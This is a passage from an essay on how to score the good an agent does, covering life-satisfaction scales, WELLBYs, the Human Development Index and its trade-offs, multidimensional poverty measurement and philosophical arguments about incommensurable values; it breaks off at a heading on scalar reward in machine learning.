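where μ is its original mean and σ its standard deviation. With c = 1, North averages 3.1 and South 4.1. South moves ahead once c passes about 0.27, because it has more very happy people and the new labels give them more weight. A similar formula stretches the bottom of the scale instead and favours the group with the smaller spread.

In a 2018 appendix, Bond and Lang reversed nine well-known findings in this way, including those on marriage, disability and age. One was the Easterlin paradox, that richer people in a country are happier than poorer ones but the country doesn't become happier as it grows richer. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, assuming happiness follows a bell curve. Stretching the bottom of the scale with c = 0.68 removes the decline. The increase becomes statistically significant at the 10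 percent level only at c = 1.87, so undermining the paradox takes much milder relabelling than establishing its opposite.

Most researchers who have replied to Bond and Lang accept the mathematics and ask how people use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, found in experiments that most people treat the steps as equal or nearly equal. They then reproduced about 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. About 60 percent of the estimates change sign under some relabelling that keeps the order, but only about 25 percent do so under a relabelling that fits how people answer. Very precise estimates, and those from natural experiments, are less likely to change sign. This is a fairly good answer to Bond and Lang when the question is whether an agent helped or harmed people.

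It is a weaker answer for a score, which also has to measure how much the agent helped. The same study found that the relative size of effects, such as that of unemployment compared with income, can change a lot even under mild relabelling. Suppose one charity moves 100 people from 7 to 8 for a year and another moves 60 people from 3 to 4. The first produces 100 WELLBYs and the second 60. If the step from 3 to 4 is really twice as large as the step from 7 to 8, the second leads by 120 to 100. Both charities do good either way, but which one ranks higher depends on an assumption about the scale.

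Some economists propose comparing medians, whose order doesn't change when the answers are relabelled. But one can't add medians up into WELLBYs, and a service for the unhappiest tenth of a town wouldn't change the town's median. Others use the time people take to answer. People whose happiness is close to the border between two answers tend to hesitate, so response times give some information about where people stand within a category.

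### One person's 7 and another's

Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way, and rejected this wherever they had the data. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) tries to measure these differences and correct for them by adding calibration questions that have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people look at the same grey square and one rates its darkness at 60 and the other at 75, the gap must come from how they use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 online workers, and these differences correlated with demographic characteristics.

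Their method separates a "shifter", which is where a person centres their answers, from a "stretcher", which is how widely they spread them. A shift does little damage to an agent's score because it cancels out when the scorer compares the same person's ratings before and after. A stretch doesn't cancel out, so if Dee uses half as much of the scale as Ed, the same improvement raises her rating by one point and his by two. An agent who mainly serves people like Dee would then get half the score of one who does the same work for people like Ed.

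This is compatible with Kaiser and Lepinteur's finding that differences in scale use are mostly unrelated to people's observable characteristics. They measured whether the steps on a person's scale are equal, and someone can use equal steps that are all smaller than other people's.

Rounding creates a related bias. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that many people use only a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. As a result, researchers had underestimated how much both contribute to life satisfaction. An evaluation of an adult literacy class could easily underestimate the benefit in the same way, since students may be especially likely to answer 5 both before and after the course. The bias also affects money values based on survey estimates of income's effect. If income matters more than those estimates imply, a point of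 satisfaction is worth less money.

### Choosing the less satisfying life

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested whether people would choose what they think would make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients at a doctor's office in Denver, students at Cornell University and a national telephone sample. In one question, people said whether they would choose a job paying $80,000, with reasonable hours and seven and a half hours of sleep a night, or one paying $140,000, with odd hours and six hours of sleep. They also said which job they thought would give them the happier life.

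The two answers agreed about 83 percent of the time across all the scenarios. When they disagreed, people tended to give up some expected happiness for things like a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness or social status. These choices were hypothetical, but in 2014 the same researchers reported similar differences among 561 medical students who had just made a real choice, ranking the hospitals where they wanted to train.

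These people wanted the job even though they said in advance that it wouldn't make them happy, so a supporter of ratings can't dismiss their choice as a wrong prediction about happiness. A father who takes the night job to pay for his daughter's education doesn't seem to be making a mistake. The total will include his daughter's satisfaction, which covers part of what he cares about, but he also cares about his own purpose and control, and his rating apparently doesn't fully reflect them. Researchers later responded to this finding by using stated preferences to weight many aspects of life separately.

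### Goods that leave every rating unchanged

Some valuable work has effects too small for a survey to detect. A crash barrier that prevents one death every ten years won't change the ratings of the 20,000 people who drive past it. HM Treasury warns against using ratings for such small risks, and for things people value without using them, like a forest they will never visit. A scorer can still count the life saved. If the driver would have lived another 30 years at a rating of 8, and death is treated as equivalent to a rating of 1, the barrier produces 30 × 7 = 210 WELLBYs. If death is treated as a 2, it produces 180, so the rating assigned to death affects this result far more than it affects the score of the befriending scheme.

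Better measurement wouldn't help with a case the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, believing they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do these things, not just experience doing them. Yet an agent who plugged in 100 people and raised their ratings from 6 to 10 for 40 years would produce 16,000 WELLBYs, worth £208 million at the Treasury's rate.

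Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he told students to imagine that they had always been in the machine and could now leave it. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's appeal to our reluctance, since attachment to the familiar seems to explain some of it. But 54 percent wanted to leave, and they would have had no reason to give up a pleasant life for an unknown one if only experience mattered.

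Life-satisfaction ratings don't reflect injustices that nobody notices. Suppose an election official throws away 500 ballots from a district he dislikes, but the result doesn't change and nobody ever finds out. No one's life satisfaction changes, so an auditor who quietly stops him next time scores zero. A defender of ratings could reply that officials who discard ballots will eventually change a result or cause a scandal, so the auditor deserves credit for reducing that risk. That is true of most fraud, but it counts only the danger to later elections, not the wrong already done to the 500 people whose votes he threw away.

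## Combining several measures in one index

An index can give credit for good work that life-satisfaction ratings miss. For example, if it includes the share of ballots counted correctly, an auditor who prevents 500 votes from being miscounted would receive some credit even if nobody ever hears about it. But the index's maker has to decide how much weight to give accurate vote counting relative to health or companionship.

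The best defence of indices is that their makers take such decisions in public and publish the formula, so anyone can recalculate the result, object to a step and press for a change. The other methods also contain judgements, such as the reference level of health in equivalent income or the rating that the Treasury treats as equal to death, but few readers of the final figure will know about them. It is also easier to draw attention away from GDP with a single number than with a list of 31 indicators.

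### Haq's vulgar number

In 1989, the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq was planning the first Human Development Report for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). He asked his friend Amartya Sen to help him design a measure of social welfare. Haq wanted one number, and Sen preferred a set of them. In a profile by the IMF (2004), Sen recalls telling Haq that one number would be "very vulgar". Haq replied that he wanted a measure "just as vulgar as GNP except it is better". (GNP, gross national product, is a total much like GDP.)

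Sen helped to develop the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income. The press coverage of the report convinced him that Haq had been right. Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005) quotes him as saying that people rarely noticed United Nations reports, but that virtually every newspaper in the world covered this one. He still thought the index was crude, and called it that in the 1999 report, according to Outlook India's *For Statisticians Only*. He accepted it because of its effect on public debate, which doesn't show whether it measures welfare well.

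The index still gets this attention. When UNDP released its 2026 report in December, Indian newspapers announced that the country had entered the "high human development" category for the first time. Mukherjee (2026), in *India breaks into high human development league for the first time*, quotes a government adviser who calls the HDI the second most widely used indicator of economic progress after GDP. But India's score had risen only from 0.699 to 0.700, the category's threshold, and its rank hadn't changed. The more important news in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) was that the global index rose by just 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 annually before 2020.

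### Calculating India's score

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the formula. UNDP normalises each indicator as in the seven steps, using a lowest and a highest value that it calls goalposts. The figures for India in 2025 come from Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026).

| Indicator | India, 2025 | Lowest | Highest | Normalised |
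|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 72.5 | 20 | 85 | 0.808 |
| Expected schooling of children (years) | 13 | 0 | 18 | 0.722 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 7.3 | 0 | 15 | 0.487 |
| National income per person | $10,332 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.701 |

For income, UNDP takes logarithms before normalising:

(ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.701.

Doubling a country's income adds about 0.105 to its income index, whether it starts at $1,000 or $30,000. UNDP's reason is that income stands for people's capabilities, and an extra dollar expands these less for richer people.

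The education index is the plain average of the two schooling figures, (0.722 + 0.487) / 2 = 0.604. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices, which is the cube root of their product:

HDI = (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699.

UNDP's published value is 0.700. Rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the gap and to move India from one category to the other.

### From adding to multiplying

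Until 2010, UNDP used the arithmetic mean, which adds the three indices and divides by three. India would score 0.704 that way, so switching to the geometric mean makes little difference to a country whose three indices are close together. It matters more for uneven countries. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on income makes up for a loss of 0.1 on health, however bad health already is. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so if a country's health index halves, another index has to double to keep the score the same.

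UNDP kept the arithmetic mean inside the education index. In Benin, children can expect 10.4 years of school but adults have had only 3.2, so the normalised figures are 0.578 and 0.213. Their arithmetic mean is 0.396 and their geometric mean would be 0.351. UNDP thinks a high figure should fully compensate for a low one in this index because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are very eager to get every child into school. A geometric mean would penalise these countries more heavily for schools they lacked decades ago.

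The 2010 change supports the claim that index makers can correct a formula, though the correction took twenty years. The first report had promised refinements, but Sagar and Najam (1998) noted that only the 1991 report had changed the method significantly.

### How far compensation goes

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the weighted power means:

score = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₖxₖᵖ)^(1/p),

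where the x's are the normalised indicators, the weights add up to 1, and the exponent p determines how much compensation the scorer allows. With p = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum, so that only an agent's worst factor counts. Here are the three agents from the first section again, with equal weights.

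| Agent | Health, trust, companionship | p = 1 (arithmetic) | p = 0.5 | p → 0 (geometric) | p = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.544 | 0.433 | 0.245 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.554 | 0.501 | 0.398 | 0.2 |

B leads under the arithmetic mean and comes last in every other column. To see why, suppose B loses a little companionship and has to make up for it with health. With equal weights, the health it needs for each unit of companionship lost is

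(health / companionship)^(1 − p) = 9^(1 − p).

The required amount is one unit of health when p = 1, three when p = 0.5, nine under the geometric mean (p = 0) and 81 when p = −1. Under the minimum, no amount of health is enough.

A overtakes B once p drops below about 0.8. At that exponent, B still needs only about one and a half units of health to replace a unit of companionship. So a scorer can put A first without thinking that companionship is irreplaceable, as long as they think that something B almost entirely lacks is somewhat more urgent than something it has plenty of.

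The minimum is too strict for most purposes. An agent with perfect health and trust scores and 0.6 on companionship would tie with A, despite being better on two factors and no worse on the third. A clinic that raised A's health score from 0.6 to 1 would get no credit. This rule makes sense when every factor is indispensable, as with air, water and food on a submarine. It is harder to defend for health, trust and companionship, since people benefit from good health even when they are lonely.

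### Where the scale begins

A practical advantage of the geometric mean over the arithmetic mean is that rescaling one measure doesn't change the ranking. Suppose a scorer counts companionship from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. Doubling everyone's companionship figure multiplies every geometric mean by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so A stays ahead of C and B. The arithmetic means become 0.8 for A, 0.667 for B and 0.9 for C, which puts C in the lead. Because UNDP uses a geometric mean, it could raise the maximum life expectancy on its scale from 85 to 90 without changing the order of any countries below 85.

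Moving the zero point has a different effect. Suppose companionship is the share of people who did not feel lonely for much of yesterday, and the scorer sets 60 percent as 0 and 90 percent as 1. A's score of 0.6 then means 78 percent, B's 0.1 means 63 percent and C's 0.9 means 87 percent. If the scorer lowers the zero point to 45 percent, the same shares score 0.733, 0.4 and 0.933.

| Agent | Geometric mean, scale from 60% | Geometric mean, scale from 45% |
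|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.642 |
| B | 0.433 | 0.687 |
| C | 0.501 | 0.507 |

B moves from last place to first, although nobody in the three towns has become more or less lonely. A pure shift doesn't change the ranking under an arithmetic mean, because adding the same amount to every figure leaves the gaps between them unchanged. A geometric mean depends on ratios, which only make sense if zero means having none of what is being measured.

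UNDP calls its minimum values "natural zeros". Zero years of schooling is a natural zero. For life expectancy, UNDP chose 20 years because no country fell below it in the twentieth century, but that doesn't show that a life expectancy of 20 is worth nothing. The $100 minimum for income allows for food and other goods that people in very poor economies produce for themselves and that official data miss. These minimums are reasonable, but others would be too, and under a geometric mean the choice can change how countries rank.

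Real zeros cause a further problem, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. UNDP met this when it adjusted the HDI for inequality. It lowers each of the three indices by the share

1 − (geometric mean across people) / (arithmetic mean across people),

which is zero when everyone has the same amount and grows as people's shares diverge. Many adults have no schooling, so UNDP adds one year to everybody's before calculating. Take two adults with one and nine years of school. Their arithmetic mean is 5 and their geometric mean is 3, so measured inequality is 40 percent. With the extra year they have two and ten, and measured inequality falls to about 25 percent. For India, the full adjustment lowers the score from 0.700 to 0.490.

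### Counting people with several deprivations

The inequality adjustment works on one factor at a time, so it doesn't show whether the people with the least schooling are also the ones who die young. UNDP acknowledges this and explains that it would need data on every factor for each person from a single survey, which many countries don't have. Where such surveys exist, the method that Sabina Alkire and James Foster published in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011) can measure this overlap.

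Their method uses two cut-offs. For each indicator, a cut-off decides whether a person is deprived, and the analyst adds up the weights of that person's deprivations. Another cut-off then decides how large the total must be for the person to count as poor. The index is

M = H × A,

where H is the share of people who are poor and A, the intensity of poverty, is the average total among the poor. A higher figure means more poverty.

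UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) combines ten indicators for 108 countries. The two health indicators and two education indicators have a weight of 1/6 each, and the six indicators of living standards have 1/18 each. People count as poor if their household's weighted deprivations add up to at least one third.

| Person | Household's deprivations | Total | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
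| Fay | Nutrition, school attendance | 1/3 | Yes |
| Gus | Nutrition, years of schooling, cooking fuel, sanitation, electricity | 1/2 | Yes |
| Hana | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water | 1/6 | No |
| Ivo | None | 0 | No |

Half of them are poor, and the average total among the poor is (1/3 + 1/2) / 2, or 0.417. The index is 0.5 × 0.417 = 0.208. If an agent connects Gus's household to the electricity supply, his total falls to 4/9 and the index to 0.194. A simple count of poor people does not change, because Gus is still poor.

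However, the poverty cut-off has odd effects on an agent's score. Clean water for Hana's household doesn't change the index, because she wasn't poor. If the child in Fay's household starts school, Fay stops being poor and the index falls by 0.083 to 0.125. Only half of that drop comes from the schooling. The other half comes from no longer counting the undernourishment in Fay's household, which is as bad as before.

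The cut-off also determines whether the index is sensitive to overlap. In the earlier example of two towns of ten people, five people in the first town are both ill and lonely, while in the second five are ill and the other five are lonely. Suppose each problem has a weight of one half. If a person must have both problems to count as poor, the first town scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. If one problem is enough, both towns score 0.5 (0.5 × 1 for the first and 1 × 0.5 for the second), so the index no longer reflects the overlap.

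Despite these drawbacks, the method works with crude data because it uses only whether someone is above or below a line. The coding problem that reversed the ranking of the two villages on trust therefore can't arise, but a slightly undernourished child and a starving one count the same. Analysts can also split the index into its parts. Khaama Press' *UN Report Finds 1.2 Billion People in Poverty* (2026) reports that 64.9 percent of people in Afghanistan are poor, with an average intensity of 55.5 percent, which makes an index of 0.360. Education accounts for 42.5 percent of that, living standards for 33.4 percent and health for 24.1 percent. An agency that wants to reduce the total can see where most of it comes from, which it couldn't learn from an HDI score alone.

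### The price of a year of life

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) calculated the price that the HDI's formula implicitly puts on a year of life. He argued that the 2010 change to the formula had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users wouldn't realise it.

The price follows from the formula. For an income of Y and a life expectancy of L, the extra yearly income per person that raises the HDI as much as one more year of life expectancy is approximately

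Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20).

If UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the same three indices, an extra year of life expectancy would be worth Y × ln(750) / 65, or about 10 percent of income, in every country. The table compares the two values. The figures for India and Benin are UNDP's, Kuwait's come from UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), and the very poor country is invented.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Price of a year, arithmetic mean | Price of a year, geometric mean |
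|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented country | $700 | 58 | $71 | $36 |
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $339 |
| India, 2025 | $10,332 | 72.5 | $1,052 | $913 |
| Kuwait, 2023 | $56,612 | 80.4 | $5,766 | $5,941 |

Most of the gap between $36 and $5,941 comes from the logarithm of income, which UNDP would use with either mean. The objection that a year of life in Kuwait shouldn't be worth 165 times as much as one in a very poor country is therefore mainly an objection to the logarithm. The geometric mean also multiplies the price of a year of life by the ratio of the income index to the health index, which cuts it by about an eighth in Benin and India and by half in the invented country. In the invented country, the HDI would rise with income growth of 6 percent even if clinics closed and life expectancy fell by a year.

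Ravallion's own figures for 2010 were more extreme, at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's figure was so low largely because of the income index's zero point. UNDP had set the minimum income at $163, and Zimbabwe's was $176, so its index was close to zero and a tiny rise in income increased it by a large proportion. With today's minimum of $100, Zimbabwe's figure would have been about $3.70, which is still very low but about seven times as high.

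Francisco Rodriguez, who worked on the 2010 report, replied that money values for longevity and schooling are irrelevant to the HDI and "incorrect" even to calculate. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that Rodriguez also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs, which he could hardly do if trade-offs didn't matter. Ravallion seems right. Rodriguez's position is stronger if read as a point about units. Income in the HDI stands for what people can do with it, and someone who lives on $700 can do a great deal with $36 a year. A geometric mean is also supposed to favour whatever a country lacks most, which in the poorest countries is often income. The reform did what its designers wanted, but it also made early deaths easier to offset.

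Ravallion's complaint about schooling is less convincing. He found that the new index valued an extra year of school at many times its economic return, but an index of non-economic value ought to count what education does for people besides raising their pay. For India, the formula values another year of average adult schooling at about $2,600, or a quarter of average income, while economists commonly estimate that a year of school raises earnings by roughly a tenth. The difference shows that UNDP has put a large value on education's other benefits, and it would have to explain why that value should be so large.

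Ravallion proposed using one of the economist Satya Chakravarty's indices, which raise each component to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging. Such an index ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with the same exponent, so it falls between UNDP's old rule and its new one. With an exponent of 0.5 and UNDP's logged income, a year of life in the invented country would be priced at about $51. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) agreed that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but found that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. He traced both faults to particular axioms and showed how to build an index without either fault.

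Ravallion could make his case because UNDP publishes its formula, and UNDP's *Documentation and downloads* provides worksheets for recalculating the indices. That supports the claim that the judgements in an index are open to criticism. But a newspaper reader who sees that India has reached 0.700 can't tell from that score that the formula treats a year of life there as worth about $900 of annual income. UNDP could answer much of the objection by printing that dollar value next to each country's score.

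## Keeping the measures separate

If UNDP published the dollar value of a year of life beside each country's score, readers could argue about whether that value was too high or too low. Some philosophers and statisticians think no such figure can be right. They would report health, trust and companionship side by side, without combining them into one score.

People in this debate often confuse incommensurability with incomparability. In *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) call values incommensurable when they have no common measure, and options incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. People can often compare things without a common measure. Most of us are sure that a nurse does more good in a year than a stranger does with one friendly greeting, though we have no unit that measures both. Incommensurable values are therefore a problem for a score meant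 to show how much more good one agent does than another. Incomparable agents would be a worse problem, because even a score that only ranks agents has to place each one above, below or level with every other.

### Small improvements

The usual argument for incomparability starts from a hard comparison. The philosopher Ruth Chang asks in *The possibility of parity* (2002) whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Her argument can also be applied to a choir for lonely people and a legal clinic that protects tenants from eviction.

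1. Neither the choir nor the clinic does more good than the other.
2. The choir adds one extra evening a year, which makes it slightly better than it was.
3. The improved choir still doesn't do more good than the clinic.
4. If the choir and the clinic had been equally good, anything better than the choir would also be better than the clinic. So they were not equally good.

The choir is therefore neither better than the clinic, nor worse, nor equally good. No score can represent this, because if both had 70 points, the extra evening would raise the choir to perhaps 70.1 and put it ahead, which contradicts step 3.

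A defender of scores can reply that the clinic may do slightly more good than the choir, by more than the value of one evening, and that we don't know enough to tell. Chang answers with a case where nothing seems hidden. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and likes neither better. A slightly more fragrant tea would improve on the first tea but still not be better than the coffee. This answer works well for tastes but is weaker for the choir and the clinic, since nobody has followed the tenants who would have lost their homes. Some comparisons that look impossible probably only lack evidence.

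Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, gives another argument against a common scale, using a point by the philosopher Peter Geach. The meaning of "good", like that of "small", depends on the noun it describes. A small elephant is not a small animal, and a good basketball player may be a bad person. Munda therefore thinks we should respond to "x is better than y" by asking "better what?" On this view, a scorer must name the respect in which agents are better or worse. But "does more good for the town" is such a respect, so the argument doesn't show that a score is impossible.

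### Friendship, respect and a common scale

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz considered how people react when offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many would be indignant, including some who would accept a well-paid job that kept them away just as long. Raz argues that refusing to weigh a companion against money is part of being a companion, so someone who would give up a friendship for enough money does not have one. On his account, friendship is neither better nor worse than money.

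If a volunteer at a visiting charity drops Mrs Jones because a new client would yield 5 percent more WELLBYs, she was never the friend Mrs Jones thought she was, and choosing by the score has damaged the good that the score measures. But a funder comparing two charities isn't acting as a friend, so under Raz's argument the funder can still judge that one of them relieves more loneliness.

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as in different amounts. We use a tool, admire a painting, respect a colleague and love a child, and each of these attitudes has its own standards. If the election official who throws away 500 ballots also raises money for a clinic, he does some good, but he doesn't make up for any of the disrespect he showed the voters. An index that averages fair elections with health could still rank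 him above an honest official who raised nothing. Anderson's view explains well why that ranking looks wrong. It is less useful to a council dividing its budget between clinics and polling stations, because respect for voters doesn't determine how many polling stations a town should have.

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines what happens when people measure different qualities on a single scale. Effects without a number tend to drop out of the discussion, and the people who do the calculations gain authority. Espeland had studied the plan for the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation at Fort McDowell. Officials could compare the loss of land with water supply and flood control, and offer payment for the land. For many Yavapai, the land was part of who they were, so valuing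 it in money at all misdescribed what they stood to lose. Espeland and Stevens also recognised that a common metric can help people without influence, because an outsider can check a calculation more easily than an insider's judgement.

### What a single number requires

Someone who rejects all weights can still use dominance, which ranked Ana above Cal because she was as healthy and earned more. With health, trust and companionship in that order, the three agents score (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) for A, (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) for B and (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) for C. Dominance can't rank any two of them, because each scores lower than each of the others on at least one factor. The pattern is the same as with the choir and the clinic. If A's health score rises to 0.65, the improved A dominates the old A, but dominance still can't rank it against B.

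Adding factors makes dominance rarer. If agents' scores on three factors were independent of each other, the probability that one of two agents dominates the other would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. With 31 independent indicators, it would be below one in a billion. Real indicators tend to rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common, but a scorer who relies on it will still leave many pairs unranked.

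The economist Gérard Debreu showed in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954) that an ordering of such lists can be turned into a score if it is complete, transitive and continuous. Complete means that for any two lists, one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Continuous means that if one list is better than another, all lists close enough to the better one are also better than all lists close enough to the worse one.

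When more of every factor is better, an agent's score can be found by comparing its list with even lists of the form (t, t, t). B's list is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). The even list is worse than B's at t = 0 and better at t = 1, so by continuity the two are equally good at some t, and that t is B's score. If a town considers B's list exactly as good as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), B scores 0.5. Anyone who thinks that no function can order agents correctly must therefore reject at least one of the three conditions. Raz and Chang reject completeness, at least when the only possible verdicts are better, worse and equal.

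Others reject continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. If health trumps companionship, the list (h, c) beats (h′, c′) when h > h′, or when h = h′ and c > c′. This ordering is complete and transitive, but no function s can represent it when both factors can take any value from 0 to 1.

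1. For each health level h, s(h, 1) must be greater than s(h, 0), so there is a gap between these two numbers.
2. If h′ is greater than h, then s(h′, 0) must be greater than s(h, 1). So the gaps for different health levels never overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each health level gets a different fraction.
4. There are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so some health levels would have no fraction left. No such function exists.

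This rules out less than it seems to, because real data are rounded. If scores run from 0 to 1 and health has two decimal places, the formula 200 × health + companionship always gives health priority. With three decimal places, the multiplier would have to be above 1,000, so the weight on health would depend on the rounding. Strict priority is easier for a yes-or-no fact. On the same 0-to-1 scale, subtracting 2 from the score of any government that tortures people puts it below every government that doesn't, though the penalty is the same for one victim as for a thousand.

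Griffin's weaker "discontinuity" applies only once there is enough of a value. It seems more plausible than trumping for health and companionship. If health trumped companionship, a town should give up all its companionship for one extra healthy minute.

### A set of scores

A set of functions can represent an incomplete ordering of agents. One agent is at least as good as another if every function in the set scores it at least as high. Özgür Evren and Efe Ok showed in *On the Multi-Utility Representation of Preference Relations* (2011) that such a set exists for any transitive ordering in which each option is at least as good as itself.

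Suppose the people of a town agree only that the score should be a weighted average and that each factor deserves a weight of at least 0.2. No weight can then exceed 0.6. A fourth agent, D, scores 0.85 on health, 0.85 on trust and 0.5 on companionship.

| Agent | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.64 | 0.78 |

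D beats A under all the permitted weights, although D doesn't dominate A. D also beats B under all of them. The table doesn't show this because their ranges overlap, but the weights that give B a score of 0.74 give D 0.78. C can finish above or below each of the others. The town can therefore rule out A and B if it can fund D, but it has no agreed reason to prefer D to C. This seems to describe what the town believes better than a single score or a list of indicators would, and the scorer only has to defend the limits on the weights.

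### Having to choose anyway

The most common objection to keeping the measures separate is that somebody still has to choose, and the choice reveals a trade-off. If the town judges by a weighted average and funds B rather than A, its choice implies a weight of at most 0.375 for companionship. A funding committee member who opposes scores also reveals weights by choosing, but hasn't had to defend them.

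The reply is right that refusing to publish weights doesn't remove trade-offs. But funding B once doesn't show that the committee thought B was better. If it thought there was enough reason to fund either, it might fund A next year without having changed its mind.

Incomplete orderings have a practical drawback. Suppose a funder who relies on dominance supports the improved A, swaps it for B and later swaps B for the original A. The funder never swaps to an agent it ranks lower, but it ends up with an agent plainly worse than the one it started with. It can avoid this by remembering which agents it has turned down and refusing to settle for any agent worse than one of those. A funder with a complete score doesn't need this rule.

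Munda's answer is multi-criteria evaluation, a family of methods for comparing options without converting the factors to one unit. A simple version compares agents in pairs and counts the factors on which each is ahead. B wins because it beats both A and C by two factors to one. The method doesn't require deciding how much companionship a unit of health is worth, but it counts each factor equally and ignores the size of the gaps, so B wins even with almost no companionship. In other cases the results are circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

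### Vague comparisons

John Broome thinks that apparent incomparability is usually vagueness, like the vagueness of "bald". *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) illustrates his argument with two candidates for a university job, A and B. It compares B with a series of versions of A, each a slightly better teacher than the last, running from plainly worse than B to plainly better. Somewhere in the middle, it is unclear how the two compare.

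Broome concludes that this whole middle zone is vague. Suppose instead that in part of the zone it is false that either candidate is better. The zone would surely have blurred edges, since no single tiny improvement in teaching would settle the matter. So near its upper edge there would be a version of A for which "B is better" is false but "A is better" is neither true nor false. Broome's "collapsing principle" rules this out, because it holds that if "B is better" is false and "A is better" is not false, then "A is better" is true. The zone would therefore need sharp edges, which are hard to believe in.

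Erik Carlson argues in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) that the collapsing principle is dubious. Wlodek Rabinowicz also doubts Broome's argument, and his *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist. The vagueness view doesn't depend on the collapsing principle, however. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the view by arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of these cases without the principle.

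The difference matters a lot to a scorer. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) describes Raz as holding that all three verdicts (better, worse and equally good) are false of an incomparable pair. On that view, any score for the pair implies something false. If Broome is right, a score is more like a legal age of adulthood. Nobody becomes mature on a particular birthday, but a law can reasonably draw a line somewhere in the vague region. A town could likewise settle on one set of weights within its agreed limits, as long as it didn't present the resulting order of C and D as a discovery.

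### A fourth relation

Chang accepts that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they aren't equally creative, but she thinks they are still comparable and calls them "on a par". Her argument, summarised in *Parity of Value* (2007), uses a very bad composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A series of composers, each slightly better than the last, could run from Talentlessi to Mozart. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, every composer in the series is comparable with Michelangelo, including Mozart.

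*Parity and Comparability*, by Henrik Andersson, suggests that this part of Chang's argument may assume what it is meant to prove. The argument also resembles the familiar fallacy that nobody can go bald because removing a single hair never makes anyone bald. Chang needs to explain why reasoning by small steps works for comparability when it fails for baldness.

If parity exists, a scorer needs a fourth verdict besides higher, lower and equal. Giving each agent a range of scores wouldn't provide that verdict. In a later paper, *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang offers a proof that intervals of value are incompatible with parity. A committee that finds the choir and the clinic on a par could fund the choir because the town has a long musical tradition, without claiming that the choir does more good.

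### Scalar reward in machine learning

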